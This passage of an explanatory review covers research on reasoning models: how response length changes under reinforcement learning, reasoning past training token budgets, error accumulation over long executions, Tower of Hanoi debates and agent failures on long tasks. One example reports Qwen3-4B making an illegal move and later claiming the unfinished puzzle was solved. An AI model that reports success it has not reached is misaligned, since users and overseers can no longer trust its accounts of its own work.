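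One proposed explanation is that habits learned on hard problems can spill over to easy ones, because the model uses the same weights for both. During training, words such as "however" and "wait" became more common both on problems the model always solved and on those it often failed. The increase was larger on the hard problems, where reconsidering can help. Once the model has written "wait", it tends to add more reasoning, even when there is nothing to reconsider.

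This evidence is a correlation between certain words and longer responses. The researchers did not test spillover directly by training a model on easy problems alone. Still, responses grew longer on problems where every answer was already right, and neither a need for more steps nor GRPO's treatment of wrong answers can easily explain that growth.

Wu and colleagues also developed a way to reduce the extra length. Their method applies only to problems where all the model's responses are correct. It truncates unusually long responses, by default those more than three standard deviations above the average length for that problem. If the average is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 200, the cutoff is 1,600. A response that loses its final answer when truncated no longer earns a reward, so training discourages it.

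### Accuracy gains without longer responses

Better reasoning doesn't require longer responses, since accuracy and length often don't rise together, particularly in models that already write at length. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results on AIME 2024 for three distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. DeepScaleR is a version of the smallest of these models that other researchers had already trained further with reinforcement learning.

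| Starting model | Further training | Average response length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | DeepScaleR | 15,498 → 9,430 tokens | 30.0% → 40.3% |
| 1.5 billion | Cutting long answers, 8,000-token budget | 15,498 → 5,151 | 30.0% → 52.2% |
| 7 billion | Cutting long answers, 8,000-token budget | 13,088 → 4,903 | 55.1% → 62.6% |
| 32 billion | Cutting long answers, 8,000-token budget | 10,299 → 4,151 | 72.4% → 73.2% |
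| 32 billion | Cutting long answers, 4,000-token budget | 10,299 → 2,622 | 72.4% → 65.3% |

The training budgets probably account for much of the shortening, because they were well below the models' original average lengths on AIME. In the last row, the largest model lost seven percentage points with a budget of 4,000 tokens, which suggests that at least some of its longer reasoning had been useful.

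Whether responses grow or shrink during reinforcement learning seems to depend largely on how long they are at the start. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of worked solutions, then trained both versions with the same reinforcement learning settings. One version's responses averaged about 2,300 tokens on AIME before reinforcement learning and steadily lengthened during it. The other version, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, started at about 15,500 tokens, and its responses fluctuated in length or became shorter. Both versions became more accurate.

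The prompt also affects response length. When the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a short prompt and once with a prompt that described the reasoning process in detail, the two models reached similar accuracy, but the one trained with the detailed prompt wrote shorter responses.

Fatemi and colleagues shortened responses with a second round of reinforcement learning on a few problems that the model could sometimes solve. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The shorter responses fit their analysis, in which training on correct answers favors brevity, because a model produces more correct answers on problems it can sometimes solve than on problems that are too hard for it.

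In some tasks, response length barely changes during reinforcement learning. In *LORE*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Alibaba to judge whether products match shoppers' searches, and saw no significant increase in output length. They conclude that long reasoning is at most a byproduct of improvement. Another possible explanation is that judging a match takes few steps, so longer responses would have helped little.

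*Logic-RL* reports that response length and accuracy rose together during training, although it is sometimes cited alongside these results for its warning that longer responses do not guarantee better reasoning. Average length grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens within 1,000 steps, and accuracy across puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89% by the end of training. The training puzzles had three to seven people, so the rise from 1% to 67% on eight-person puzzles is length generalization in problem size, though only by one person.

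### Rewarding length directly

If longer responses caused better reasoning, rewarding length should improve it. Chen and colleagues tried this. They gave a correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer −1, then added the fraction of the available context that the response used. A correct answer that used a fifth of the context would get 1.2 points, and a wrong answer that used all of it would get 0.

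One method Chen and colleagues tried lengthened responses faster than any of the others but reduced accuracy. Training only on problems whose correct answers were longer than their wrong ones also made responses longer and less accurate. They concluded that longer responses result from improvement rather than cause it.

The harm came at least partly from the token limit. As responses grew, more of them hit the limit before reaching an answer. The experiment shows that length is a bad target, but it does not show that extra reasoning is useless when a model has enough tokens to finish. Rewarding words such as "verify" and "alternatively", up to 20 per response, also made responses longer, without the same loss of accuracy.

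### Growth within the token budget

During reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it has written itself, and none of them can exceed the token limit, so even large increases in response length are not usually extrapolation. Responses from Xie's model averaged 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,096. Chen and colleagues began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B and gradually raised it to 20,000, so the trained length rose along with the response length. To test whether a model can reason past its trained length, researchers have to allow it more tokens after reinforcement learning than during it.

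Responses may still become longer than solutions from an earlier training stage. In the parity experiment they did not, because the longest pre-training solutions already had 50 steps. Outside researchers cannot make the same comparison for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because DeepSeek has not released the pre-training data.

Growth in length is also poor evidence that a model has learned a new procedure. Responses can lengthen because the model chooses a longer method more often, because long wrong answers are penalized only weakly, or because habits spread to easy problems. Some of the best evidence that models construct new procedures comes from cases where solutions got shorter. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-rewriting experiment, the model learned to merge steps because its token budget was too small for it to write them all out.

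## Reasoning past the token budget used in training

A language model extrapolates past its training budget if it becomes more accurate when allowed to write more tokens per response at test time than it was allowed in training. Most reasoning models gain little from the extra tokens, and some do worse with a large budget than they would have without that training.

### Why models stop near the training budget

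*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to reasoning past the training budget of H tokens. During reinforcement learning, a solution that needs more than H tokens earns no reward, so the model learns to finish before H. If it goes past H, it is continuing a longer text than any it wrote during that training, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive.

Token positions past the training budget are often not new to the model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 can process 262,144 tokens, but when Wu and colleagues gave it competition problems, about 99% of its responses ended within 16,000. Developers rarely publish the training budget, so Wu and colleagues infer that it was about 16,000 tokens. The model can read much longer texts but has had little training in writing them.

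In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on AIME 2025 and found that accuracy generally leveled off at about 16,000 tokens, with little gain from there to 32,000. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) compares training budgets of 8,000 and 24,000 tokens. With both budgets, accuracy leveled off soon after the model reached the limit used in its training, which suggests that the training budget caused the plateau.

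A larger training budget can help even if the test budget stays the same. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) compares models trained with different token budgets, each allowed up to 4,096 tokens at test time. Raising the training budget above 256 tokens did not clearly improve accuracy on problems like those in training, but accuracy on less familiar problems kept rising.

### Models that lose accuracy at larger budgets

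Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small models with GRPO and compared each with its starting model at many test budgets. At the training budget of 4,000 tokens, the trained Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 percentage points higher than its starting model on AIME problems. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 30.2 points lower and used only about 5,000 tokens on average, while the starting model used 27,000. The other two models showed the same reversal.

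The gain at 4,000 tokens came partly from finishing within the limit, which the starting model never did on AIME problems. Cutting off the starting model's reasoning and making it answer at once raised its accuracy from 0.6% to 9.4%. The trained model scored about 35%, so it had also learned to reason more efficiently.

The researchers then varied the training to find the cause. The table shows AIME accuracy at four test budgets. The GRPO versions had a training budget of 8,000 tokens.

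| Training | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| GRPO on easier problems | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| GRPO that makes unfinished responses give an answer | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
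| Rejection fine-tuning on solutions that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on longer solutions, cut at 4,000 tokens and made to answer | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

In the last two rows, both sets of solutions were short and correct, but only the set with interrupted reasoning reduced accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Training on short solutions is therefore not enough to cause the problem. The model seems to lose its ability to use a large budget when it learns from unfinished reasoning. Training on easier problems does less damage because fewer responses hit the limit.

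Dr. GRPO gave almost the same results as GRPO, so GRPO's length bias was not the cause. None of the variations kept both GRPO's full gain at 8,000 tokens and the starting model's accuracy at 64,000. But the results for most variations come from a single training run, and all the models were small.

The drop in score was much smaller on some other tasks. On graduate-level science questions with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token budget scored only 2.2 points below its starting model and used an average of 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200.

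### Forcing a model to continue

Developers can easily prevent early stopping, though it is not the only problem. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called budget forcing. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces the marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" and finds three. The program can also shorten reasoning by inserting the end marker early.

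*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions. Budget forcing, which adds "Wait" when the model tries to stop reasoning, raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gain leveled off after six forced continuations, and too many could send the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports inconsistent results from adding "Wait". On most problems the answer barely changed, and on some the model switched back and forth between answers.

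Zavidnyi and colleagues added "Wait" up to four times to make the Qwen model they had trained with a 4,000-token budget keep reasoning. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME did not improve. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning and not just taught it to stop early. But the forced continuations added only about 2,600 tokens on average, while the model before this training wrote about 22,000 more tokens than the trained one. The experiment shows that adding "Wait" does not restore long reasoning, but the trained model might still benefit from it if another method could elicit it.

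### e3: training a model to keep searching

Setlur and colleagues tried to train a model to make good use of extra tokens without any forcing. Their method, e3, has three parts.

The first is that the starting model should be better at checking answers than at finding them. Suppose a model's guesses are wrong 90% of the time, but it always recognizes a correct one. It then succeeds within five guesses 41% of the time and within twenty guesses 88% of the time. Extra guesses don't help if it can't tell right ones from wrong ones. More steps therefore make this kind of search more likely to succeed, even though they add opportunities for error in a long calculation.

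The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In Countdown, where checking an expression is much easier than finding one, models trained with budgets of 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving at test budgets 8 to 16 times as large. In multiplication, where checking an answer is about as hard as calculating it, 16 times the budget raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. A model first fine-tuned on multiplications with many intermediate checks gained more from a larger budget after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to extend checking that the model already does.

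The second part, the penalty on wrong answers, can lengthen responses without improving them, as in the experiment by Fatemi and colleagues. But a model that is good at checking may use the extra length for another check or attempt, and training rewards those that lead to a correct answer. Without the penalties, the number of attempts per response on Countdown stopped growing and accuracy was lower. In multiplication without the added checks, removing the penalties made little difference to how often the model checked its work.

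The third part raises the difficulty of the problems and the token budget together. On easy mathematics problems, a model trained with a 4,000-token budget did best at that budget but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Training with a 16,000-token budget from the start was harder to optimize, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a budget of 8,000. A model trained on hard problems with an 8,000-token budget learned to give up early.

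e3 therefore starts with easy problems and chooses a budget for each stage. If J(B) is the model's accuracy with a budget of B tokens, the rule is to choose the smallest reasonable B for which

J(2B) ≤ 1.2 · J(B).

The training budget, B tokens, should be large enough that a model that solves 50% of the problems at B solves no more than 60% at 2B. Most responses can then finish within the budget, but longer ones still have a small advantage. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on easy problems with a budget of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with 16,000.

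The model trained with e3 kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its final training budget. It scored 43.8% on AIME 2025 and 24.7% on HMMT 2025, both school mathematics contests, while the starting model scored 35.5% and 22.2%. These were the best results the researchers knew of for a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. e3 also gained much more from a larger budget than budget forcing, which prolonged reasoning by adding "Wait" two to eight times.

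e3 exceeded the token budget of its own reinforcement learning by extending its reasoning to 32,000 tokens, but it may have been recovering an ability from an earlier stage of training. Setlur and colleagues mention that the post-training of Qwen3 models used outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens.

The researchers also argue that e3 finds new solutions, because it improved pass@32 as well as pass@1. On AIME, however, the gain shrank from 8.3 points with one attempt to 2.0 with 32, which is less than one problem out of 30. Most of the improvement was therefore on problems that the starting model could already solve sometimes, as we would expect from selection or strengthening. In very long responses, the model still tended to repeat earlier parts of its reasoning.

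### Reasoning Cache: many short rounds

Wu and colleagues avoid very long responses altogether. Their method, Reasoning Cache, works in rounds:

1. The model reasons about the problem for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It summarizes this reasoning and any earlier summary in one or two paragraphs.
3. A program discards the reasoning and keeps only the summary.
4. The model starts again with the problem and the summary, and can check the earlier work, refine it or try a different approach.

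In twelve rounds, the model can write a total of 192,000 tokens without writing more than 16,000 at a time. This takes about a twelfth as much attention computation as a single chain of the same length.

The method can work without special training, but the researchers also trained a model to reason better from summaries. For each problem, they ran three rounds, chose two of the summaries and had the model write eight solutions from each. They then used GRPO to reward the correct solutions. Later in training, they started from saved summaries so the model could practice later rounds without repeating earlier ones.

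Several versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were compared with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model of the same size specialized for long reasoning. The tests included AIME, the November 2025 HMMT contest, IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) and FrontierScience (physics, chemistry and biology). Models that reasoned in rounds had a budget of 192,000 tokens on AIME and HMMT, and 256,000 on IMO-AnswerBench and FrontierScience.

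| Model and method | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench | AIME 2025 | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one response of up to 16,000 tokens | 39.8% | 40.9% | 46.0% | 23.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, one response of up to 32,000 | 48.3% | 42.1% | 54.8% | 21.5% |
| Specialized reasoning model, one response of up to 81,000 | 62.5% | 53.8% | 81.3% | 25.7% |
| Trained to check and correct its full previous response, in rounds | 62.1% | 52.3% | 61.2% | 31.9% |
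| Starting model with Reasoning Cache | 56.7% | 46.3% | 59.4% | 29.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, then Reasoning Cache | 60.2% | 53.4% | 66.0% | 33.5% |
| Trained for Reasoning Cache | 66.3% | 58.0% | 74.9% | 34.1% |

The model trained for Reasoning Cache reached nearly 70% on HMMT with about 512,000 tokens. The specialized model did better on AIME, but those problems are older, so they are more likely to have been in its training data.

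On HMMT, the rounds alone raised the starting model's score by about 17 points, and training for Reasoning Cache added about 10 more. On IMO-AnswerBench, the rounds added only about 5 points, and training added about 12 more.

Another test used problems that the starting model had failed in all of 256 separate attempts. Given 16 attempts of 256,000 tokens each, the starting model solved 20% of them using Reasoning Cache, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Those 16 attempts use up to about 4.1 million tokens, roughly as many as 256 attempts of 16,000 tokens each. Building on earlier reasoning therefore seems to help more than starting over each time.

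### One long chain or many short rounds

e3 and Reasoning Cache extend reasoning in different ways. With e3, the model has to keep a single chain going as the text grows longer than any it wrote in reinforcement learning. With Reasoning Cache, each round stays within the trained length, and a program takes care of the repetition. The result at 512,000 tokens shows that the model can improve on a summary many times. It does not show that the model can follow one line of reasoning for 512,000 tokens. The saved summaries also gave it practice at later rounds, so the jump from training to testing is smaller in rounds than in tokens. Some agents rebuild their context between rounds in a similar way.

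Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, show how much a short context can help an unchanged reasoning model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked through 64 unrelated multiplications in one continuous response, it got 46.9% right overall but fewer than 5% of the last few. The later problems were no harder, so the text that had built up before them probably caused the drop.

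When a program cut the text every 2,048 tokens and kept only the last 256, the score rose to 74.0%. Adding summaries from a separate model trained to write them raised it to 82.2%, and using a rule to record exactly which problems were finished raised it to 87.5%. The model could already multiply, but it needed a short context and a reliable record of its place in the list.

Cao and Xie also trained summarizers for competition mathematics, using only the first 4,000 tokens of each solution. Given a total of 128,000 tokens, their method scored 10 points higher than a single chain on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. *The Markovian Thinker* also reports gains past the training length, for a model that reasons in chunks. The model was trained with a budget of 24,000 tokens, but it kept improving with 100,000 more and solved some AIME problems only after reasoning for up to 140,000.

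Short rounds lose information because a summary leaves out most of what the model has tried. Wu and colleagues expect their method to help less on problems that require searching through many possibilities, where the model needs a record of every option it has ruled out. The method also helped the specialized reasoning model less, because that model sometimes ignored the summaries or left out important details when writing them.

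## How errors accumulate in long executions

A model can fail a long task even if it can do every step, as Cao and Xie's multiplication test showed. Sinha and colleagues treat this as a failure of execution, which they distinguish from planning (deciding which steps to take) and knowledge (the facts that the steps require).

### A running sum with the plan supplied

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, it received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. For example, if "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the total after both words is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39.

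The researchers measured both task accuracy and turn accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct given the previous total, even if that total is wrong. If a model answers 60 instead of 57 and then correctly subtracts 96 to get −36, it has failed the task, but its second update is correct.

In the first experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

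Larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task needs no extra knowledge. The hard part seems to be keeping a running total. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly fell, and it fell faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

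### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in reach

Sinha and colleagues also used the reach formula to work out how accurate a model has to become for its reach to keep doubling, as METR has measured for software tasks. If reach at 50% success starts at one step and doubles once per period, the step accuracy p needed after t periods is

p = 2^(−1/2ᵗ).

A reach of 8 steps requires 91.7% per-step accuracy, 16 steps requires 95.8%, 32 requires 97.9%, and 64 requires 98.9%. Each doubling of reach requires about half as many extra percentage points as the one before.

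The formula does not imply that such growth will continue. Each doubling requires the error rate to halve again, and the formula gives no reason to expect later halvings to be easier.

The researchers also compared leading 2025 models, this time with written reasoning. They measured how many words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below gives the constant step accuracy that would produce the same result.

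| Model | Steps in one turn | Equivalent step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's reach was 18 times Gemini's, but their equivalent step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

A transformer can in principle add many numbers at once, so these counts may overstate how many steps the models performed in sequence. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they managed much longer chains with it.

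### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the running-sum experiment, turn accuracy fell as the task went on, even though this measure does not count earlier mistakes against the model. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain the decline.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share of them were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

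A model's tendency to make more errors after earlier ones may come from pre-training, in which it learns to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before. Another wrong total fits well after a long list of wrong totals. Matching the earlier text is also useful when a model picks up a new task from a few correct examples in the prompt.

Larger models were more accurate over long executions, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still dropped when the researchers inserted errors into the history, so early mistakes are likely to make the rest of a run less accurate.

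### What trained reasoning changes

Earlier errors no longer lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models when the models reasoned in writing before each answer, which reinforcement learning had trained them to do. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Training could have produced this gain by making the models' steps more reliable, by reinforcing a habit of checking earlier answers, or by teaching them a new procedure. A checking habit is the least likely explanation. When Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. They also told models to check the previous total before each update. This barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner and accuracy then fell sharply.

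There is also little sign of a new procedure. The Qwen3 models still self-condition when thinking is switched off, so training did not remove the weakness from the model as a whole. Non-thinking models also improved when a program deleted all but the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new words.

The best explanation for the resistance to earlier mistakes is that training selected for a habit of working out each turn in writing. Gemma 3 models could do this when prompted, but they stopped if the researchers removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The trained Qwen3 models kept reasoning even with it removed. This complicates the comparison, because the Gemma models' reasoning stayed in the conversation and gave them a longer and messier history to read.

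Strengthening probably explains part of the increase in steps per turn. Prompting a model to reason in writing raised the number, and models trained to reason did better still. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100. Those two results differ in both training and the use of written reasoning, so to measure strengthening, researchers would need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, letting it reason in writing both times.

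### Puzzles that models stop solving

Much of the debate about long executions began with puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

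The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, versions without trained reasoning did about as well or better while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They also wrote less reasoning near this point, although most had plenty of tokens left.

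Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, but failed to carry it out. This is supported by Shojaee's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire 10-disk solution, so those early moves were no harder.

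In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B made correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle through move 22, then made an illegal move at move 23 by placing disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It output another 40 moves and ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved, although a solution takes at least 127 moves.

#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Some models had stopped partway and written that they were doing so to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though there were few trials.

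Output limits cannot explain most of the Tower of Hanoi failures. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, and the models' accuracy collapsed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues responded that the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Models can write a program that solves the puzzle, which shows that they know the algorithm and fits Sinha's explanation that they fail in execution. But writing the program does not test whether they can follow the algorithm for hundreds of moves.

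Another criticism, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was better founded. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which can't be solved. They removed these from a revised version of the paper, and noted that the models had mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

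Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output limits as the cause of failure in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted from the resulting position. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies that took turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

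On solvable river crossings, however, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. Failures there look more like search or planning errors than execution errors, so what is called "collapse" can have different causes in different puzzles.

#### Newer models on longer puzzles

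Newer models get further, but how far varies by model and puzzle. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, well beyond most other models, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved a Rubik's Cube at level 6. No model solved level 5 of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

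A model that follows an algorithm but makes occasional errors can fail suddenly as puzzles get larger, although Utsho and colleagues interpret such failures as a sign that models match patterns instead. With 99% step accuracy, a model would complete a five-disk Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time, a seven-disk one 28% of the time and a nine-disk one less than 1% of the time. The study's difficulty levels are also hard to compare between puzzles, and it labels an answer a "collapse" whenever the answer is incomplete or a program cannot read it, so the label covers other problems as well as faulty reasoning.

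### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without trained reasoning, for one move per call. Each call contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy fall in long conversations.

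A steady error rate of one in a thousand would still ruin a million-move solution, so the system took a vote on every move. It sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance of completing s moves is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

Suppose a model votes repeatedly on each move in the Towers of Hanoi, and a move is accepted once it leads the alternatives by a set number of votes. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing a 20-disk puzzle without an error. A lead of two gives about a 35% chance, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

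This calculation assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent, which was not quite true. One move, for example, took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the system discarded very long answers and those in the wrong format. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting helped very little in Sinha's running-sum experiment. One likely reason is that all the votes were based on the same long history, including its mistakes, while Meyerson's system started each call with a fresh context.

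The length of task the model could complete on its own did not change. A program divided the task, kept the record and corrected mistakes, much like the program that ran the rounds in Reasoning Cache. The method also needs someone to supply a strategy and to define steps small enough that the model's most common answer to each one is correct. In many real tasks, working out those steps is a large part of the work.

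### Where agents break as tasks get longer

Self-conditioning also seems to occur outside artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and looked for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough because whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of judgment.

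In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied agent failures more systematically with a benchmark called HORIZON, which covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, which is eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. A simple task therefore counts as short even if an agent wastes 50 actions on it.

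They lengthened operating system and database tasks mainly by inserting extra necessary steps, such as permission checks or filters. For websites and robots, they combined several independent tasks into one.

For GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success usually held steady or declined slowly at first as tasks were extended, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very small extensions, and success on robot tasks fell steeply from the start. Operating-system and database tasks could be extended further before success dropped. These differences don't show which domains are harder, because one extension adds a different number of actions in each.

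Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types.

| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl, a robot puts it in the matching one |
| Planning error | A robot tries to stack blocks before clearing the space |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and all later analyses use it |
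| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products but later buys a refurbished one, although the instruction is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | Figures that the agent needs have dropped out of its context |

The first four types made up 72.5% of failures and the last three 27.5%. Self-conditioning would mostly fall under history error accumulation, though that type also includes cases where the agent reasons correctly from a wrong earlier result.

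A language model did the labelling, and the researchers checked it on 40 failed runs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the language model and one human. The model can therefore reproduce one person's judgments, but the experts disagreed with each other fairly often. The error types also overlap, since forgetting an instruction may cause an agent to plan badly.

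### Whether better models are enough

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger or stronger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures, and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and checking their work. Their experiment does not test this directly, because it compares two models from about the same time and does not vary model size within a family. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed on the longest web, operating-system and database tasks, but this would happen whenever both scores approach zero, and stronger models might still break down later.

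Later planning results favor stronger models more than Wang and colleagues expected. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places agents in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules and act on them over many turns. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, every leading model at first scored below 1%, including GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes failures much like HORIZON's planning errors and false assumptions. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without turning it into a plan, while Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory and acted on it.

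The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC-AGI-3 record then rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and to 30.2% with Claude Opus 5. The benchmark's creators attribute Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. This is good evidence that a new model can greatly reduce planning failures, but weaker evidence about the effect of scale, since a new model may differ from earlier ones in its training as well as its size. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can understand a new environment, not how well they perform when a familiar task gets longer.

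Sinha's experiments suggest that whether scale helps depends on the type of failure. Larger models kept a running sum for longer and handled long histories better, but scale did not eliminate self-conditioning. Trained reasoning and shorter histories did help with it. Software can matter as much as the model, as the 20-disk solution shows. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, reports that the same model can complete longer tasks with better software around it, but calls it an open question how much each contributes. Running HORIZON's tasks with several sizes of one model family and the same software would test the claim about scale more directly.

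## Agents past their trained number of steps, and measured time horizons

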